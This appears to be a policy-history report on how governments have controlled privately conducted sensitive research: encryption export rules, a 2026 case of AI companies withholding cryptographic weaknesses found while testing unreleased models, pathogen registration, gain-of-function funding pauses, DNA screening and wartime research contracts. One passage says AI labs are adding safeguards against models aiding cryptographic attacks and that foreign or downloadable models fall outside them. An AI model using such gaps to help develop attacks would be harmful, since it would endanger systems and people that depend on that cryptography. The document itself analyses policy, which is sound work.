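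The NSA also influenced encryption through standards. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and businesses used for decades. The NSA asked IBM to shorten the cipher's keys from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. In 1979 Inman called the charge that the agency had tampered with the standard "totally false", but declassified documents show that the bargaining took place. Companies followed the standard because their products had to work together, so this private negotiation affected far more encryption than any order to an inventor did.

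From the first publications to the rules of 2000, strong encryption took more than 20 years to become a normal part of products sold around the world. Export controls may not explain all of that delay. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners encrypted less than the NSA had feared because, outside governments, there was a supply of good systems "but no demand for it." If he is right, the controls mattered mainly from about 1992, when the internet began to create the demand, and gave the government perhaps eight years of delay.

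Even in those years, anyone determined to have strong encryption, including spies and criminals, could get it. PGP was free. In the mid-1990s, Eric Young in Australia wrote a free library of strong encryption, which American law could not restrict. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999. The controls therefore mostly delayed strong encryption for ordinary users, who relied on whatever came with their software. That delay may still have been valuable to the NSA, which collects a great deal of traffic from careless people and badly run foreign offices.

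The export rules weakened ordinary users' security. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one of Netscape's 40-bit messages in eight days on borrowed computers, and by 1997 a Berkeley student needed three and a half hours to break a 40-bit key. Weak export modes stayed in web servers long after the rules had gone, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using them. Inman changed his mind. After the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter's design, he said that if he had the decision again he would ask how quickly strong systems could reach private companies.

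### The December 2026 disclosures

A recent case resembles the voluntary review. On December 2, 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings. They said the newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses, and that both companies would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

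In 2026, as in 1981, researchers outside the government found something the NSA cared about, and officials saw it before the public did. The companies described consultation and mentioned no legal order. But in the 1981 system, authors submitted papers they meant to publish, and the agency asked for changes to two of 46. Authors could also take disputes to a committee with a majority of outside appointees. In 2026 the companies announced the result but withheld everything others would need to check it. They gave no date for releasing the rest and announced no comparable way to resolve disputes.

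Anthropic had handled other results differently. In July 2026 it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, neither of which threatened systems in use. At the end of November it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Consulting them before publication is much closer to the review of 1981. The company seems to decide how much to publish based on whether anyone could use the result against systems now in service.

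Withholding the methods has a stronger justification than the secrecy orders of 1978 had. Defenders need time to replace the vulnerable systems, so the secret has to last only until they finish. Nobody could have withdrawn Diffie and Hellman's idea, and it did not endanger anyone in the way that a broken cipher endangers a bank. The British government's cyber agency, which learned of the discovery through classified channels, said the discovery was new and valid, and that the agency did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency referred questions about the missing details to the NSA.

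Outsiders meanwhile had to guess, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the companies and the administration coordinated their message. The NSA may also have given rivals a hint when it told operators of sensitive networks to remove several methods that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies, though it did not say that any of them was broken.

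How long the secret will last is uncertain. Two companies found the weaknesses independently within months, so a third could too, and it would now know there was something to find. Georgy Flyorov similarly inferred in 1942 that there was secret work under way, because Western physics journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

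AI laboratories are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The NSA had no such control in the 1970s. It could ask mathematicians not to publish, but it could not limit their ability to do the research. The safeguards do not apply to a foreign laboratory with an equally capable model, or to anyone who can download one.

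## How did the government bring private pathogen laboratories under registration?

Dangerous microbes, like plutonium, are physical things, so a law can restrict who holds them. But microbes grow, so a thief needs only a trace, and people can collect many species from sick animals or soil without stealing anything. Before the mid-1990s, American rules restricted who could hold some animal and plant pathogens, but officials found no similar rules for pathogens that kill people.

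In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and links to the white supremacist organisation Aryan Nations, bought plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. No law barred him from owning them. *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015) describes how the supplier accepted a faked letterhead, shipped three vials, and grew suspicious only when Harris rang to complain that they were late. Police found the vials unopened in his car's glove compartment. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud.

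Morse, a microbiologist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), co-chaired the committee that designed the response. Congress adopted the committee's plan in April 1996. The CDC listed the most dangerous germs and toxins, which became known as select agents, and from April 1997 any laboratory that shipped or received one had to register. Laboratories that only kept agents they already had, such as anthrax, did not have to register.

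That gap became obvious in the autumn of 2001, when somebody mailed anthrax spores. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, especially the Ames strain that had infected the victims. The CDC could name only the laboratories that had sent or received anthrax since 1997.

### From transfer to possession

The USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed on October 26, 2001, made it a crime to possess any biological agent, listed or not, in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. The maximum sentence is ten years. The act also barred "restricted persons" from holding select agents. Restricted persons include people with a serious criminal conviction or indictment, users of illegal drugs, anyone in the country unlawfully, and most nationals of states that the US government classes as sponsors of terrorism.

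The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 then extended the registration requirement from transferring pathogens to possessing and using them, and let officials inspect the laboratories. It gave the Agriculture Department a parallel list for diseases of animals and crops. New regulations replaced the old ones in February 2003, about sixteen months after the anthrax letters.

The duty to register comes from possessing a select agent. The University of South Florida's *Biosafety Program* summarises the 2002 act as binding "all persons in possession of any select agent". Congress used its powers over crime and commerce rather than grants, so companies that have never received federal money must register, as state universities must. The rules mostly govern physical agents and what people do with them, so they have largely avoided the free-speech objections that cryptographers raised.

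### What a laboratory has to do

A company that wants to test a plague vaccine on live bacteria must first submit a form listing the agents it wants, the rooms, the work and every person who will have access. It must appoint a responsible official, who answers to the government for compliance, and write security and safety plans. Inspectors visit before the government issues a certificate, which typically lasts three years. The company must submit an amendment to add a room or change the aim of the research.

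The FBI checks each person's records against the categories of restricted person, and the approval lasts three years. In 2024 the FBI identified 18 applicants as restricted. Four appealed, and none succeeded.

Plague is also a Tier 1 agent, a category that the government created after a 2010 executive order for the agents most open to catastrophic misuse. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must have three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm, and must continually assess their staff. The government added the staff assessments in response to the anthrax letters. The FBI concluded that the spores came from an Army laboratory and that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax scientist there, had sent them. Ivins, who died in 2008 before any trial, would probably have passed a records check.

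Some experiments need separate approval, such as making a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors rely on. Unlike the funding pauses on risky virus research, this rule applies no matter who pays for the work. In 2024 the programme received two requests for approval, both to make botulinum toxin by genetic engineering, and granted them.

Laboratories must report any theft, loss or accidental release at once. Holding a select agent without registration is punishable by up to five years in prison, and the 2002 act set civil fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation. Hospital laboratories that find an agent in a patient's sample don't have to register first, but they must report it and then destroy it, pass it to a registered laboratory, or register themselves.

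### How many laboratories, and how many are private

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Agriculture Department run together, had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024 and 8,902 people with access, according to its latest annual report. Companies made up 39 of the organisations and private non-profit bodies 12, so 22 percent were clearly private. Another 82 were universities and colleges, which the report does not split into private and state. If all 82 were private, the share would be 58 percent.

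Registrations have fallen from 291 in 2015. They may have fallen further since January 2025, when a rule published in the Federal Register (2024) removed three species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people, from the list. Laboratories supervised by the CDC had registered those three agents more often than any others.

Registration can take years. Officials approved seven new registrations in 2024, of which one was applied for that year, four in 2023, one in 2022 and one in 2019. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, for instance by building or refitting their laboratories.

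### What registration cost research

In 2010 Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues published the best-known attempt to measure how much the laws hindered research, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected papers on two select agents, anthrax and Ebola virus, from before and after the laws. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not on the list. They counted papers, authors, newcomers to the field and collaborations between institutions, and calculated the number of papers per dollar of research funding.

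Most of the counts went up. Researchers published more papers on both agents after 2002, more institutions took part, and the work did not retreat into a few large centres. But each paper cost much more. Morse gives the figures:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
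| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on *Klebsiella*, an unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive, so the laws can't account for the whole rise. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

Even those numbers probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for work on these agents rose greatly after September 2001, and *Klebsiella* is a poor guide to how a sudden increase in funding affects a small field. Morse adds that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research or for the rising cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. The study itself acknowledged that its data were soft.

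The interviews are some evidence that the rules caused some of the increase. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman told Grant that some scientists said paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was being spent on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, waited about a month for access to the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months just to get into the laboratory where they trained to work there, though Army rules accounted for part of that. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had died of the infection.

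In a later survey that Morse cites, however, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the system.

Some of the burden comes from agents that perhaps no longer belong on the list. Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025), in *Trimming tiers*, found no public criteria for removing an agent. The list grew to 79 agents by 2008 and shrank to 66 only after the 2010 order. They argue that listing an agent discourages research on the vaccines and treatments that would make it less dangerous, so it stays listed. They propose fixed thresholds, such as an effective vaccine, that would trigger a review of whether an agent should stay on the list. They welcome the December 2024 review's explanation of its reasoning, which was better than those in earlier reviews.

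### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

Many biologists learned what the new climate meant from the case of Thomas Butler, a professor at Texas Tech University in Lubbock. In 2002 he had brought back plague cultures from patients in Tanzania for research that the CDC, the Army and the Food and Drug Administration reportedly encouraged. On January 13, 2003, he reported 30 vials missing from his laboratory, and FBI agents arrived within hours. Butler eventually told them he had accidentally destroyed the vials.

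Prosecutors brought 69 charges, most of which concerned payments from drug companies that Butler had kept from his university, rather than plague. The jury convicted him on 47, according to the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Thomas Campbell Butler* (2005), which upheld the verdict. Of these, 44 concerned his contracts with the companies, and three arose from a shipment of plague bacteria to Tanzania, which he had sent without the required export permission and with a false description on the waybill. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of every charge over bringing the bacteria into the United States.

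He received two years in prison. The judge had reduced the sentence from a possible nine years, according to the journalist Malakoff, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences met to help him find work afterwards.

Scientists could reasonably conclude that Butler's financial dealings ruined him and that a careful researcher had little to fear. They could also reasonably conclude that reporting missing vials, as the system needs researchers to do, had led the FBI to investigate every part of a professor's affairs. Respondents to the survey that Morse cites worried about breaking the rules by accident. If the rules frighten people out of reporting losses, they undermine their own purpose.

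### Lapses inside the government's own laboratories

The worst known failures of 2014 happened in federal buildings. In June, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to colleagues in less protected rooms, believing it had killed the bacteria. Dozens of staff had to be treated as possibly exposed. In July, workers found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington, where no one was supposed to have any. The following year, the military discovered that it had mistakenly been shipping live anthrax, to 86 laboratories according to The Scientist.

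Most of these places were registered, but registration did not ensure that a procedure for killing spores worked, and inspectors could not examine a box that everyone had forgotten. Penalties were also weakest at these places. The health department's inspector general had received 68 referrals from the CDC and found violations in 30, according to testimony quoted in Azizi Search's *Select Agent Program*, but no federal agency had paid a fine.

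Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and none in 2024. The nine losses in 2024 were mostly bookkeeping errors. Some thefts may have gone undetected, because someone could take a droplet from a vial and grow more of the pathogen, leaving the vial in place. A clean inventory is therefore only moderate evidence that nobody stole anything.

### Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose at an old warehouse that housed an unlicensed private laboratory. The laboratory became national news the next summer. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that it held 1,000 genetically altered mice and poorly stored infectious material. KVPR (2023), a local radio station, named COVID-19, malaria, HIV and hepatitis among the diseases that agencies investigated there.

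None of those four is on the select agent list, so the owner had no duty to register them. The committee also described apparent samples of Ebola virus. Holding them would have been a serious crime if they were real, but nobody can say whether they were. The CDC declined to test unlabelled samples, citing protocol, as Han reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Its staff spent two days on the site, according to the Office of Rep. Jim Costa, and left the city and county to dispose of everything, at a cost of $350,000. Local officials had to rely on a decades-old city ordinance.

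In May 2026 a jury convicted the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, on all 12 charges. They covered fraud in the sale of COVID-19 tests, faulty medical devices and a false statement to regulators, and none was for holding pathogens (The Business Journal, *Federal jury convicts Reedley biolab figure in COVID test fraud scheme*, 2026). Zhu had still not been sentenced in late October (KMJ, *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley*, 2026).

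The programme inspects laboratories that have come forward, and it has no routine way to find the others. Representative Kevin Kiley told the House in 2026 that officers had raided another illegal laboratory, in Las Vegas, with the same operators. The CDC has proposed a new form for reporting discoveries of unregistered select agents, according to WorkTraining's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*. In May 2026 Costa and other House members complained in a statement on Capitol Releases that the select agent list leaves many dangerous pathogens untracked.

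### Why a list of organisms ages

A longer list would have covered Reedley's samples but burdened thousands of ordinary medical laboratories. It would also have left a deeper problem, which is that the list in effect defines agents by their taxonomic names, as the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman point out. That works if people can get a virus only from nature or from someone who has it.

Gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, removes that condition because it can let a laboratory build a virus without getting a sample from a supplier. A customer sends a company a DNA sequence and receives the matching DNA. In 2002 researchers in New York built live poliovirus this way from its published sequence. In 2018 a Canadian team, with money from an American drug company, reported that it had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from purchased fragments.

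Officials have expanded the list to keep up with genetic engineering. It covers genetic material that can by itself produce a listed virus, and since 2021 it has included any hybrid of the COVID-19 virus that carries the disease-causing genes of its deadlier relative, SARS. That entry defines a pathogen by how it is made. But officials have to anticipate each hybrid before they can list it, and the list would not cover a new organism with a dangerous trait and no listed parent.

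The companies that sell DNA are a better point of control, because they can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Many do so voluntarily. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. Both relied on federal funding to make buyers comply, so a company spending its own money could still order from a supplier that did not screen.

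## Why do pauses tied to federal funding miss privately financed laboratories?

The gap in DNA screening is common to all funding conditions, which are rules that bind a laboratory only because it accepts government money. Officials can usually write such conditions without a new law, so they are a quick way to pause research. The argument that they cannot stop it has four steps:

1. A funding condition binds by consent. A university agrees to it when it takes the grant, and the usual penalty for breaking it is losing the money.
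2. A laboratory that takes no federal money has not agreed to anything.
3. When the government stops paying for a kind of research, private laboratories may therefore lawfully continue it, and researchers who lose their grants may lawfully look for another sponsor.
4. So the research continues or moves, unless something else binds the people who pay for it privately.

Hardly anyone disputes that a pause on federal funding does not legally bind privately financed laboratories. The claim that they will carry on the paused research is a prediction, and it depends on whether private sponsors want the research and whether anything besides federal grant terms restrains them.

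### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off some of these experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The request had no legal force, even for scientists with grants, but scientists almost everywhere seem to have observed it.

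In 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, proposed precautions that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then turned into guidelines. From June 1976, NIH grantees had to match each experiment to a level of containment and could not do the riskiest experiments. Companies without NIH money could ignore the guidelines.

The race to make human insulin in bacteria showed how the restrictions could hinder a grantee. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard needed the highest level of containment to work with the human gene, so in September 1978 it took its materials to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. That month Genentech, a Californian start-up, announced that its bacteria had made human insulin. Its collaborators had built the gene from chemicals, which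 largely avoided the restrictions, and the company had no grant to lose.

Even so, many companies said they would follow the guidelines. They had several reasons:

- Liability. If a microbe escaped and hurt someone, a jury might treat a departure from the federal guidelines as negligence.
- Local law. In February 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone doing such research there, whoever paid for it. Several other towns, and the states of Maryland and New York, also passed laws.
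- Reputation. The public was frightened, and Congress was considering bills to regulate private laboratories. Companies that behaved well could argue that no law was needed, and none of the bills passed.

The companies objected to disclosing projects in advance and to a ten-litre limit on cultures, which was far too small for manufacturing. From 1980 NIH let them register projects voluntarily and promised to protect their trade secrets. The evidence that they complied comes mostly from the companies, since no federal inspector checked. But the precautions cost little for most experiments, and NIH relaxed them as researchers found that the dangers were smaller than they had feared.

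### Embryonic stem cells

On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. Scientists obtained the cells by destroying embryos, which Bush and many of his supporters thought wrong. Federal grants could pay only for research on cell lines that already existed on that date. His administration counted more than 60, but only about 21 became available to researchers.

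Private money had paid for human embryonic stem-cell research from the beginning. Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos, so James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human lines in 1998 with money from the company Geron and other sources. After 2001 other sponsors paid for more of the work. In 2004 Douglas Melton's team at Harvard announced 17 new lines made without federal money. That November Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research over about ten years, when NIH was spending roughly $25 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. Connecticut, New York and other states also set up funds.

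The restriction still made research harder. Lawsuits held up most of California's money until 2007, and universities bought duplicate equipment so that nobody would use a federally funded microscope on an ineligible cell line. President Obama lifted the limit in 2009.

The president's funding rule gave private and state sponsors no reason to hold back, because they wanted the research and did not share his moral objection to it. State bans on embryo research, such as South Dakota's, also applied to privately funded work.

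### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

The gain-of-function research that worries officials changes a pathogen so that it causes worse disease or spreads more easily. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams made H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hoped such work would show which wild strains to watch and help companies prepare vaccines. Critics feared an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

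On October 17, 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that summer, the Obama administration announced a pause in new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The announcement (U.S. Government, 2014) also encouraged researchers without federal money to pause such work voluntarily.

The government did not fully control even the projects it funded. In answers published that November, officials explained that they had stopped work under contracts, but that the pause was voluntary for work already under way on grants (U.S. Government, 2014). They did not pause computer modelling, experiments that produced no infectious virus, or most surveillance of natural strains.

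NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and sent letters about them to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* put the final number at 21. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", and NIH let ten of the 21 projects resume, five on influenza and five on MERS.

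Nobody published a similar count of private projects. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, but most of that is probably ordinary drug and vaccine work. Few investors would pay to make bird flu more contagious, so the pause may have stopped most of the American experiments it was aimed at, even though it bound only federal projects. A funding pause can work fairly well when the government funds almost all of the research in question.

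Some researchers moved to safer methods. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, who had led one of the bird flu studies, told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that his team had been studying mutations in a system without live virus (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). Once the pause ended, he planned to test how those mutations affected viruses.

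Officials had expected the pause to end within a year, but it lasted three years and two months. It ended on December 19, 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a review of proposals to create, transfer or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. One of the eight review criteria required that no safer method could answer the research question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected that this test could be too easy to pass. Only the dangerous experiment can answer a question as narrow as whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets.

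The reviewers were stricter than he had feared, but HHS lists only four proposals that they reviewed. Two were influenza projects whose funding was paused in 2014 and restored in 2019, after the researchers agreed to changes. The other two were referred in 2019 and 2024, and the reviewers rejected the parts involving enhanced pathogens.

An applicant denied federal funding could still look for private money, though a laboratory that used a virus on the select agent list would have to register regardless of who paid for the work. In 2022, Boston University researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant on an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. NIH officials complained that they had learned of the experiment from news reports. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and did not need to tell them. It did have approval from Boston's public health commission,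 because the city regulates such laboratories directly.

### The 2025 order

On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) defines this to include research on any infectious agent or toxin, not just three kinds of virus, if the research could have serious consequences for society. NIH carried out the suspension that June through its *Implementation Update* (2025). The notice, which the University of Maine quoted to its researchers, also covered "unfunded collaborations/projects", so NIH could withdraw non-financial support as well as funding.

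Under the wider definition, the government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a news feature on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026). Some scientists said tuberculosis was a poor fit for a rule about catastrophic risk because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

Trump also gave the White House science office 180 days, until November 1, 2025, to develop and carry out a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal money. If officials lacked the legal powers to do this, they were to send him a proposal for new legislation by the same date.

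The main policy under the order was more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, banned federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would need "additional statutory action", and a working group would explore how to manage privately funded research. The policy only "strongly encouraged" laboratories without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, though it warned that those that did not might find it harder to get federal funding later.

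The replacement rules for DNA screening appeared on November 5, 2026. From October 2027, when they take full effect, recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the laboratory machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The DNA suppliers must check every order of 50 or more DNA letters, and the machines must refuse jobs that have not passed screening. The rules still do not cover privately funded buyers, as Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to the whole market. Nineteen months after the order, nothing officials had issued under it directly bound a company that took no federal money.

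### Conditions that reach beyond the grant

The government can extend a funding condition beyond the project it pays for. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on sex discrimination in education covered only Grove City College's financial aid programme, because that was where the federal money went. Congress changed the law in 1988, so federal money for any part of a university now generally brings the whole university under the ban.

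NIH uses the same approach for genetic engineering. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant-DNA research must follow NIH's guidelines in all such research, including work that a company sponsors. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a general biohazard policy that would also cover unmodified germs that cause human disease.

The July 2026 policy on dangerous research likewise affects whole institutions. A university with federal life-science money must check all its life-science research against the definitions and report each year any privately funded experiments that meet them. One researcher's violation can count against the university, which could lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more life-science money for up to five years. If the university lies about compliance, it could also be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets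 the government recover three times its losses. Fear of these penalties may lead a university to cancel a doubtful private project to protect the rest of its work, but the policy requires it only to identify and report such projects, not to stop them.

Conditions this broad can also conflict with the First Amendment. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make AIDS charities adopt its opposition to prostitution as a condition of funding, because the requirement controlled what they said outside the funded programme. An agency could probably require safe handling of viruses throughout a university more easily than it could restrict what privately funded researchers publish.

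The other way a condition can spread is by becoming normal practice. This happened with recombinant DNA, when companies feared the same accidents as the government and also worried about local regulation, lawsuits and legislation in Congress. Suppliers can also spread a condition. A company that sells DNA to both universities and private firms may find it simplest to screen every order, much as software companies once preferred to sell one version of a program everywhere.

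Private groups can also start a norm. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private organisations wrote screening software for companies to use voluntarily after the 2002 poliovirus experiment. But screening costs money, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for it. Major American DNA companies have endorsed a law that would bind all their competitors, which suggests they do not expect good practice to spread by itself.

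Private laboratories are most likely to adopt a pause voluntarily when they share the government's fear, the precautions are cheap, and someone else can punish them for carelessness. They are much less likely to do so when they could overtake their rivals by ignoring it. AI companies that depend on investors' money are in that position, and losing federal research grants would hardly hurt them.

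## How did Washington direct private laboratories in the Second World War?

In the Second World War the government recruited most of the country's leading laboratories by offering contracts that they were willing to sign. These included the laboratories of rich companies, which officials could not have controlled through grant conditions because the companies didn't need grants.

Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation. In the spring of 1940 he learned that military officers had little idea what science could do for them and that scientists did not know what the armed services needed. He proposed a committee of civilian scientists to organise weapons research, and President Roosevelt approved it on June 12, almost eighteen months before Pearl Harbor. Its eight members included the presidents of MIT and Harvard, and Frank Jewett,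 who headed both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences.

At its first meeting, in July 1940, Bush's committee decided to pay existing laboratories rather than build new ones. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* describes the alternative, a plan for several large government laboratories that would have drawn their staff from universities and companies. Moving so many people would have taken time and disrupted the training of new scientists.

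Washington needed no emergency powers to set up the National Defense Research Committee. The Council of National Defense, a group of cabinet secretaries that dated from 1916, created the committee, and Roosevelt paid for it from his discretionary budget. In June 1941 he absorbed it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Vannevar Bush directed and Congress funded, and which could also develop prototypes and pay for medical research. *Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) linked the new office to the unlimited national emergency that Roosevelt had declared a month earlier, but the office could still only offer laboratories contracts, not give them orders.

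### Who chose the problems

Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, reconstructed the office's procedures, partly from accounts by the people who ran it, who had reasons to praise it. (Gross is the economist who studied the wartime secrecy orders.)

Ideas for weapons came from the office's own scientists, the armed services or allied governments. A small section of civilian specialists, in regular contact with military officers, turned each idea into a plan that named possible contractors and estimated the cost and time. The committee voted on the plans every week and Bush made the final decision, though he could approve an urgent request immediately. In medicine, laboratories proposed the work themselves. More than thirty committees of medical researchers graded the proposals, and the office usually funded the ones they recommended.

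Bush's main condition was that a project should help win the current war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he expected the rockets to matter only in later wars. The office also mostly left basic research alone, since it would rarely produce useful results in time.

### How a contract worked

The office's staff began with a register of university laboratories, their equipment and their scientists, which they called "the Bible". They looked for the laboratory that could start soonest with the fewest new people and buildings. The office could review a project within a week and send a letter of intent. Contractors usually began work weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. MIT, for example, started its radar research on November 10, 1940, several months before its contract was final.

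The contractor promised to study a stated problem and report its findings by a set date. It did not promise to succeed, and the office did not tell it which methods to use. Contracts often ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that the office would extend them if the work went well.

The historian Geiger describes the financial principle as "no-loss and no-gain." The government repaid the direct costs of research and added an allowance for overhead, such as electricity, libraries and accounting. Universities could claim overhead of up to 50 percent of salaries and wages, according to a Congressional Research Service history that AIP (1994) summarised. Companies reportedly started at 100 percent of direct labour costs, but the only source for that figure is a popular article, Hayadan's *America in a test tube 3*.

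Patents caused more trouble than money. At first the committee insisted on deciding alone who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. The committee wanted their best researchers to leave the companies' own projects and work at cost. A company might then find that the government had licensed its competitors to use an invention that built on years of the company's own work. After long negotiations the committee wrote a second clause, which people called the long form because of its length:

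| | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided whether to seek a patent | The contractor had first choice | The government |
| Who usually owned the patent | The contractor, if it applied | The government |
| What the other side received | The government got a permanent free licence for military and national defence uses | The contractor got whatever rights the government chose to grant |
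| Where the office used it | Mostly company research | The big university laboratories and most medical research |

The companies bargained well. The committee had wanted a free licence for every government use, but settled for defence.

The office could also renegotiate contracts when the stakes rose. Some early contracts for research on nuclear fission used the long form. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to control the bomb project through patents as far as possible, and the office retroactively converted those contracts to the short form. Manhattan District (1946), the official history of the Army's bomb project, records later compromises that let companies that brought their own expertise to production work keep some rights to use their inventions outside the atomic field. Du Pont, however, insisted on having no patent rights from the plant it built at Hanford, in Washington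 State.

### Secrecy, publication and the draft

The office let its divisions share only the information their work required. In March 1944 The Harvard Crimson reported that researchers could not see how their own work fitted into the whole. Medical research was more open, and the office circulated non-confidential progress reports among its investigators.

Control of publication extended beyond the contractors. Gregory Breit's voluntary review of fission papers became the model for a general system, which the National Academy of Sciences took over in June 1940. Within a year, 237 journals covering every field of defence research had agreed to cooperate. Editors could therefore send the Academy papers even by scientists who took no government money, though the system still depended on the editors' consent.

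Laboratories also had to keep their staff out of the army, which conscripted more than ten million men. In 1941 The Harvard Crimson explained that the law forbade blanket deferments for any institution. The local draft board decided each case, and a deferment for essential work lasted at most six months. The office's personnel section helped contractors with these cases, and experts received thousands of deferments, according to *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress guide. A laboratory with a war contract could argue that its chemists were doing war work, which would have been much harder for a laboratory without one.

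### Why the laboratories agreed

Most scientists had friends or relatives in the forces. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, later wrote that "human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle." By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, the research already involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists.

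Universities had been wary of government money because they feared officials would interfere with their research. The flexible contracts eased that fear, and the overhead payments kept war work from draining their budgets. Companies cared more about patents because they were giving up time they could have spent on their own products. They could also hope for production orders, since the office looked for contractors that might later manufacture what they developed.

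Patriotic companies still refused some of the government's terms. In 1940 they held out for the long-form patent terms. Many drug companies that worked on malaria never signed a formal contract, perhaps because of the short-form patent terms, and shared their compounds in confidence instead. The malaria programme's final survey listed compounds from more than 100 firms and institutions.

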